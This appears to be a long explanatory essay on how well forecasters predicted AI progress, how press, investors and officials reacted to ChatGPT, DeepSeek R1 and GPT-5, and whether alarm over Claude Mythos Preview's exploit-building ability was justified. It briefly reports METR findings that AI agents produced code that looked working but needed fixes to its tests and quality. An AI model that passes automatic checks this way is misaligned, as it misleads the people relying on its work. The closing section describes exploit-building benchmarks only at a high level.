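The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. Some respondents had help with FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported that it scored 24%. Cotra had answered about a week earlier. When she reviewed her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too low on FrontierMath and too high on the other benchmarks. Her high forecasts, like the crowd's for SWE-bench Verified, show that people who take AI very seriously can also overestimate its progress.

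The crowd's largest benchmark error was on cybersecurity, where the best score rose by 47 points instead of the expected 27. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might bring scrutiny.

The survey also covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so this forecast alone wasn't a serious failure. But many respondents had argued that models wouldn't give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and judging by OpenAI's rating, they were wrong. Respondents did better on cybersecurity and model autonomy, giving 60% and 65% chances to rating increases that both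 happened.

Respondents' most striking error was underestimating revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' revenue at the end of 2024, which was actually closer to $6.4 billion. But even if revenue had tripled from $6.4 billion, the high end of the growth many respondents assumed, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. These respondents also overestimated how much other Americans would worry about AI.

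### Eighteen months of underestimates

Accuracy on one benchmark in 2025 didn't carry over to the next year or to other forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had joined an expert forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026. He didn't expect 97% until 2030. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

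Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the forecast the AI Digest's readers had made eight months earlier for the end of 2025.

He gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. Near the bottom of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index makes the point more exactly when rearranged:

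α(C − D) = ln[score / (1 − score)]

On a single benchmark, α and D are fixed, so equal steps on the right-hand side mean equal gains in capability, C. FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% in December 2024 to about 41% a year later, a gain of 3.5 on this scale. It then rose to 94% by September 2026, a gain of 3.1 in about nine months. Extending the 2025 trend would have given about 91% by September. This calculation uses only three scores and was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the jump of 53 percentage points was mostly the previous year's progress continuing slightly faster.

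Most other forecasts in Todd's review were also too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panelists expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but they did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. The forecast for workplace use was closer. Most panelists expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

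The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026 and had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The 2066 forecast from Grace's first survey, for theorems worthy of a top journal, was therefore about 40 years too late.

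Forecasts that simply extended a trend could also be too low. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence published Cotra's forecast that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of the year, close to what the existing trend implied. The record reached 174 in November, although revisions to the scale make the comparison inexact. Cotra also expected the longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

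### Promises from company leaders

Company leaders mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd finds that they were slightly too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as wrong, three of them from company leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

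The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a count of hits and misses treats a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true, while Todd considers how late it was. The predictions on the website are also the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average. Neither source shows that the leaders were wrong about the direction of progress, but customers who planned around their dates would often have been disappointed.

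Bold forecasts have sometimes been more accurate than cautious ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, several models were statistically tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Todd also rates *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Even that scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

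### When the most bullish forecasters are surprised

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

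Less than three months later, the forecast dates moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

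The main evidence Lifland and colleagues cite is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI itself. They infer that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7, roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. However, METR would not be surprised by a total speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, which by the same arithmetic puts AI's effect between 1.2 and 2.4 times. It is too early to score the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that their modeling may contain errors.

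### Steady progress, repeated shocks

The size of the error depended on who was forecasting. Superforecasters, who did well on other subjects, underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most, probably because assuming little change works better in politics than in a fast-moving field. AI experts did better in the tournament but made large errors in surveys. Steinhardt suspects that incentives and effort matter, because formal forecasts with a little money at stake were much more accurate than the informal remarks he heard from colleagues. Forecasters can also learn from their errors, as Steinhardt did within a year and Todd did by the end of 2025.

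Steady progress will keep surprising forecasters who don't learn from their errors. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 14 points every year, but forecasters expect 10, halfway between that pace and the older one of 6. After a year, the score will be four points above their forecast, or about three and a half months of progress. If they then expect another 10 points from the new score, they will be four points too low again the next year. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, which would make the surprises larger on measures such as the time horizon.

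Promotion has the opposite effect. Suppose a company leader promises to deliver in six months what the trend would deliver in twelve, which is the middle of Todd's range. Six months later the best model has gained seven points, exactly on trend, but anyone who believed the promise expected fourteen and will be disappointed.

People now also judge progress against the AI Futures Project's new forecast. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, those who relied on that forecast may call the year a disappointment, even if the best models have gained another 14 points.

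## Did the reactions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 match the size of each advance?

People have treated a small technical step as a revolution and a large one as a failure. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat interface to a model much like those it had offered to developers for most of a year, and a million people signed up within five days. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a model that OpenAI already sold, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was far better than GPT-4, but many reporters took it as a sign that progress was stalling.

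| | ChatGPT (November 2022) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people compared it with | Earlier chatbots | American companies' lead and spending | The leap to GPT-4, and OpenAI's promises |
| Gain over the best existing models | Small | None | Small |
| Press and public | Fascination | Talk of China catching up | Talk of AI "hitting a wall" |
| Investors | A rush into AI | Nvidia down 17% in a day | Little visible reaction |
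| US officials | Hearings within months | A "wake-up call" | Claims that fears of imminent superhuman AI were mistaken |

### ChatGPT put older abilities within reach

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit when it launched. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) cites a Forbes report that the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn before changing its mind. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." Willison (2023) also quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

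ChatGPT was not much of a technical advance. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had made ChatGPT by *fine-tuning*, or further training, a GPT-3.5 model that had finished its main training in early 2022. The company had released a similar model, InstructGPT, that January. Developers could already use such models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, but OpenAI had not promoted them to the public.

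For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. John Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of the earlier models. The team had mainly added examples of conversation to the training data, which made the model better at working out what a user wanted. Users could also correct it and try again. In IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023), Brockman credited a "super simple" interface and free access.

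OpenAI's researchers knew what ChatGPT could do but were surprised by its popularity. Most of the public had not seen what language models could do, so many people learned of several years' progress at once. They were very surprised because their expectations were out of date, even though the model was little better than earlier ones.

The reaction to ChatGPT was far too large relative to the change from InstructGPT. It looks more reasonable relative to the level AI had already reached, which few people outside the field had noticed. The interface itself also mattered, because an ability that only programmers can use does less good and less harm than one that anyone can use.

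ChatGPT's popularity also changed what OpenAI paid attention to. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team had not thought of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 produced all the same kinds of unwanted output. She said that many problems the company already knew about became critical after the launch because ChatGPT was so popular. By March 2023, OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft. Companies and investors around the world were by then rushing into language models, and governments soon took an interest too.

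### DeepSeek R1 and the price of Nvidia

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier and had already announced a stronger successor, o3.

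Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek had said in December that training V3, the model from which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covered V3's final training run, but not the earlier research and experiments or the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Many people nevertheless compared it with the far larger sums that American companies were spending on AI as a whole.

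On January 27, Nvidia's share price fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, later argued that people had overreacted to R1, an ordinary good model that was "substantially behind the frontier". He blamed the misleading cost figure, stories about Chinese momentum and a pleasant free app that displayed the model's reasoning. The test scores suggest that R1 was closer to o1 than his description implies, though o3 was further ahead.

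A share price is a clear case of an expectation-relative judgment because it already contains a forecast. Investors pay for the profits they expect a company to make, so results that everyone expected shouldn't move the price, however good they are. Suppose investors thought that Nvidia would be worth $4 trillion if AI companies kept needing ever more chips, and $2 trillion if they learned to manage with far fewer. These figures are invented, and the example ignores interest and risk. If investors gave the first outcome a 75% chance, they would value Nvidia at:

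0.75 × $4 trillion + 0.25 × $2 trillion = $3.5 trillion

If news about DeepSeek cut that chance to 45%, the value would fall 17%, to $2.9 trillion, even with Nvidia's chips and the abilities of AI models unchanged.

The fall is also weak evidence of whether investors thought AI had become more powerful. A cheaper way to train good models is an advance in AI, but it could hurt a company that sells training chips. It could also help that company if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. Demand for Nvidia's chips did hold up, which Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes to developers needing exponentially more computing power to keep progress going.

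The timing is also odd, because by January 27, R1 had been out for a week and the cost figure for a month. If share prices reflected everything that was publicly known, neither fact should have moved them that day. Mowshowitz argues that investors suddenly noticed things they could have known already. DeepSeek's app had become popular in the meantime, but that was news about how much attention DeepSeek was getting more than about what the model could do.

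### Bond yields around 30 releases

One day's trading in one company's shares is weak evidence about how investors respond to AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked for a broader reaction in US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* These bonds are not directly tied to any AI company, so beliefs about AI should affect them mainly through beliefs about the whole economy. A bond's *yield* is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it pays out, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises.

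A simple version of the theory that links AI to yields is:

real yield ≈ ρ + γg + p − allowance for uncertainty

Here ρ is people's impatience to spend, and g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow. The term γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of an outcome after which savings no longer matter, such as human extinction or limitless abundance. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or don't expect to survive, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. In this theory, news that raises hopes of rapid growth or fears of extinction should raise yields.

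Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, using a regression to account for overlapping windows. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce a change as large.

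Long-term yields fell around the releases instead of rising. For some bonds the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point, and yields were still lower about six weeks later. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result remained statistically significant with a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, but not with the 30-day window.

The researchers also checked whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around each release. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where it moved earlier. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the surprise was larger, meaning the forecast moved earlier by more. This relationship was not significant in the longer window.

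The direction of the change is hard to explain. If the simple theory is right, the average release made investors expect consumption to grow 0.049 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. The second figure is twice the first because the calculation sets γ at 2. It would be strange for faster AI progress to have either effect. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might enrich people who save most of what they gain, and their savings would push yields down. It might also make government debt look safer by raising expected tax revenue.

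The study is decent evidence that investors responded to something around these releases, but it doesn't show whether they became more hopeful or more afraid. It also rests on few events, and one of them, the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The fall in yields remains statistically significant when the researchers leave out any single date, but not when they leave out certain sets of two or three.

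Open-weight models like R1 complicate the result further. Andrews and Farboodi left DeepSeek out of their main sample, but they got similar results when they added it and Meta. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, reports that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, so AI's combined effect on yields may be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 index of large American companies showed much of a pattern around the 30 releases, so Nvidia's fall in January 2025 looks like an exception.

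### What people expected from GPT-5

OpenAI's promotion and the model's name had set very high expectations for GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model scared him and compared using it to having an expert with a PhD on any topic, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Shortly before launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*.

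The name GPT-5 raised expectations even among people who ignored the promotion. GPT-2 had amazed researchers by writing coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 by doing useful tasks from a few examples, and GPT-4 by passing a bar exam. The number had also come to stand for the amount of computing used in training. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford writes that each half step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then to GPT-4.5, supposedly meant ten times as much effective computing. By that pattern, GPT-5 should have used ten times as much as GPT-4.5, but Wildeford thought OpenAI wouldn't have enough chips for that until the end of the year.

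Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argues that the model didn't deserve its name, because it was a refinement that OpenAI would once have called 4.5. If OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5 instead, it might have avoided the bad headlines. Wildeford would have given the name to o1, the company's first reasoning model. Either way, OpenAI would have released the same models on the same days, but people would have drawn a different conclusion about the pace of progress.

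Careful readers had a better reference point. In a February 2025 post, reproduced in LifeArchitect's timeline of GPT-5, Altman described GPT-5 as a system that would combine much of OpenAI's existing technology, including o3. Wildeford used past trends to predict that METR would measure a time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The result was 2 hours and 17 minutes, slightly below his central forecast but well within his range, so he concluded that GPT-5 was disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations.

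### A bad launch and a quick verdict

GPT-5's launch on August 7, 2025 made the model look worse than it was. GPT-5 was a family of models with a *router*, a program that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned for longer. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning and that the router promptly failed. Paying customers soon got the older models back. Users also complained about tight limits and a colder personality, and more than 4,000 of them signed a petition to restore the older GPT-4o. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things."

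The faulty router also led many people to test the wrong model. Mowshowitz points out that they judged GPT-5 by its fast version, when the reasoning version was the real test of how far AI had advanced. Others couldn't see the improvement because they asked simple questions, which earlier models already answered well.

Reporters quickly drew conclusions about the whole field from GPT-5. *New Scientist* wrote that "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down," and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

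The *Financial Times* also quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, as saying it made sense to focus on applications over abstract ideas such as *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. It left out his next sentence, in which he warned that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper added that sentence after he complained, but many readers had presumably seen the first version.

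Investors were calmer than reporters. Mowshowitz notes that the stock market barely reacted to the release, and Obsolete reports that Altman said business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after it. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim fits the industry's revenue, which grew far faster that year than forecasters expected.

### How large the advance was

The *New Scientist* article argued that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked for examples, the reporter pointed to two benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. But both benchmarks were close to saturation, and on MMLU no model could have gained more than 14 points over GPT-4, a third of the previous jump.

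Epoch AI tried to make a fairer comparison. For each pair of models, it chose benchmarks that were widely used at the time and on which the older model scored poorly, then counted the percentage points gained. It found large improvements both times. Epoch AI acknowledges that the choice of benchmarks is subjective, and choosing tests with low starting scores leaves more room for improvement. But for three of the tests it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later, usually better versions, so it probably understated GPT-5's improvement over the original.

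The time horizon allows a direct comparison across all three generations. METR's estimates, as Obsolete reports them, were nine seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI puts the improvement at 36 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That looks like a modest slowdown, but GPT-5 also had less time to improve. A simple calculation takes this into account:

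| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in time horizon | 36 times | 25 times |
| Number of doublings | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |
| Months per doubling | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The time horizon therefore grew slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of a stall.

The disappointed users may still have noticed something real, since automatic scoring can make models look more useful than they are. METR research from August 2025, quoted by Transformer, showed that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without fixing its tests, formatting or general quality. Equal gains on a scale may also not matter equally to people. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and learning to do so opened up uses that no later improvement could open up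 again.

### Why frequent releases make progress look smaller

Most people compared GPT-5 with the best models of the previous few months, including OpenAI's own o3, rather than with GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3, released in April 2025, scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150. A gain of three points in under four months is close to the usual pace, but too small to feel like a new generation.

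The size of the step that people see depends on how fast models improve and how long they wait between releases:

visible step = rate of progress × time since the last comparison

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 held the top score on the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Progress sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, but new leaders arrived so much more often that the typical step between them shrank from 6 points to less than 2.

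Epoch AI attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases, not slower progress. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI released few major updates and had little competition. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, and its rivals released many more models. People who had followed every release had already been impressed by most of what GPT-5 could do.

Early announcements can likewise make a release less surprising. In December 2024, OpenAI showed results for o3 that far exceeded forecasters' expectations. When the public got access the following April, Wildeford writes, o3 seemed underwhelming compared with the expectations the demonstration had set.

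### What the disappointment could teach

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a *New Yorker* article about GPT-5, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the letdown revealed a real change in how AI was improving. The leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, he explains, came from *pretraining*, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Companies had made their models and the amount of text much larger each time. After GPT-4, he says, this brought smaller gains, and companies turned to *post-training*, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compares this to souping up a car instead of building a better one. In his view, post-training could raise scores on specific benchmarks but not produce the broad leaps that company leaders were promising.

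Newport's argument doesn't depend on the faulty launch or the number in the model's name. If companies could still have produced a GPT-4-sized leap by making models bigger, one of them would probably have done it. None did, which is evidence that such a leap had become harder or more expensive.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model. He took that as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from *reinforcement learning*, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers.

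He also changed his forecasts. At the start of 2025, he had thought larger reinforcement learning runs could plausibly bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. That had not happened, although the horizon had grown faster than its historical average. He therefore lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because steady progress made him more confident that the trend would continue.

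Like many of the reporters, Greenblatt was disappointed, but he had written down what he expected, so he could say which possibility had become less likely. Wildeford similarly thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning would bring ultrafast progress, but he otherwise kept his view of the pace of AI.

Even this modest lesson holds only if GPT-5 was close to the best OpenAI could do, which is doubtful. Altman said the company could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve it to everyone who wanted it, so it made one that was cheaper to run. A reader of Greenblatt's post raised the same objection, asking whether he was reading too much into one release. The performance of a model designed to be cheap is better evidence of a company's priorities than of the technology's limits.

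### What later models showed

Later models soon provided evidence against the claim that AI had stalled. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was four points above GPT-5 after a little over three months, almost exactly what a rate of 14 points a year would give. The same analysis found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. The speedup began around April 2024, more than a year before reporters announced a slowdown.

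By November 2026, the record was 24 points above GPT-5's score, more than the 18 points the trend would have added over those 15 months.

Greenblatt's more careful update has also turned out too cautious so far. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's result to about 15 hours by November 2026. The best models had reached about 40 hours by then. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is approximate, but that change probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

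Newport's point about pretraining is harder to settle. A higher score could come from any part of a model's training, so the returns from bigger models may well have weakened even as AI progress as a whole sped up. But he also doubted that post-training could keep delivering large leaps. If the returns from pretraining did weaken, the results since then suggest that other methods more than made up for it.

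### Whether the verdict reached Washington

Several officials said publicly that rapid progress toward superhuman AI now looked unlikely. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong," using a common label for people who fear an AI catastrophe. He rejected the prediction that one model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become superintelligent. The leading models were instead clustering around similar scores and repeatedly overtaking each other, he wrote in the post, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

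Sacks wrote that there was "strong improvement" in AI, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his warning that the situation could change. But the gap between rival models is a poor measure of how capable they are. If five companies all improve quickly, their models can remain similar in capability while each becomes more dangerous.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, saying that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Mowshowitz's later post *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*). Mowshowitz objects that one model in line with the trend can't prove this, unless "imminent" means within about a year.

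The evidence that the verdict spread more widely is weaker. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. His firsthand account is useful, but it reflects only one person's contacts. Transformer predicted that policymakers would "no doubt" pick up on the story of a slowdown. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to selling American chips and models abroad.

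It is even less clear that GPT-5 changed any policy. Obsolete notes that President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China shortly after Sacks's post, but Nvidia had announced in mid-July, several weeks before GPT-5's launch, that the government would let those sales resume. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed the sales, also thinks officials had already chosen this course and GPT-5 merely gave them a new talking point. Sacks and Krishnan used the disappointment in their arguments, but their statements don't show that it changed officials' minds.

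### Do small, frequent releases help people adapt?

OpenAI has long defended frequent releases, which it calls *iterative deployment*, as a safety measure. Its launch post described ChatGPT as the latest step in this approach. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that society needed time to get used to more powerful AI. Transformer, which quotes his testimony, agrees that iterative deployment mostly worked until GPT-5, because trying each model themselves helped policymakers understand how quickly AI was advancing.

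ChatGPT's release offers some support for the argument. The public had little contact with language models for years, then had to adjust all at once to abilities that had built up in the meantime. More frequent public releases would have made the shock smaller and given people more time to respond.

Obsolete counters that small releases stop people from responding at all. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, each further improvement seemed trivial, even as the total kept growing. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released open-weight models that it judged "may marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models. A series of such increases, each of which sounds safe, can end with a model that helps someone start a pandemic, and no one can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Attention could fade as it did with unusual weather, while the danger grows.

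The two arguments are compatible, because frequent releases can both give people more experience with AI and make them less likely to notice how far it has come. Which effect is stronger probably depends on which models people compare. If they compare each model only with the last, they see a series of small steps and can miss the larger change that a model from two years earlier would show them. OpenAI can't control the size of those steps by itself, because its rivals release new models every few weeks.

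Obsolete concluded that another shock like GPT-4's was unlikely unless AI became able to automate AI research. The next year, Anthropic caused a shock with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

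## Was the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in proportion to its abilities?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, the company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

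Attackers could use such flaws before anyone fixed them, so Anthropic gave the model only to organizations that would use it for defense. The program, Project Glasswing, started with large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. By June, Anthropic was adding about 150 more, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

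Later tests largely supported Anthropic's claims about the model's skill at building attacks, but the evidence that it was much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker.

### The alarm and the doubts

The alarm began on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). According to Fortune, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said the model's abilities required urgent international cooperation. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that also publishes on AI risk, described "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

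Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused it of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. After seeing what the model found in his code, he called the hype "primarily marketing" in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that British government testers had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that it was generally available.

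### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Some of this disagreement came from confusing the skill of finding vulnerabilities with the skill of writing exploits. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software that someone could abuse, and an *exploit* is a working way to abuse it. A burglar who notices that a bank's back window doesn't latch still has to get past the alarm and into the vault. Similarly, many vulnerabilities only let an attacker crash a program, and an exploit that does more may have to get through several layers of defense.

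Attackers need to both find flaws and build exploits for them, but defenders can often manage with only the first skill, because they can repair a flaw without exploiting it. A sudden improvement in building exploits is therefore more worrying than a similar improvement in finding flaws. Exploits still have some use for defenders, since a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real.

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on June 11, Epoch AI examined them separately.

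### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. It combined the scores using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compared the newest models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

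Someone who had planned a bank's defenses around that trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026. The overlap between the two models' ranges doesn't make it likely that the models were equal, because Epoch AI measured both against the same line, and an error in the line would move both estimates in the same direction.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from new, harder tests. Anthropic's researchers describe two of them in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component using 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the standard setup, although one succeeded with two flaws using proprietary software.

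ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of programs. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157, more than ten times as many as the 15 built by Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI estimates that only about 584 of the flaws could lead to a full attack, which puts Mythos Preview's success rate at about 27%. The model still failed on most of the flaws, even though the testers had switched off some standard defenses.

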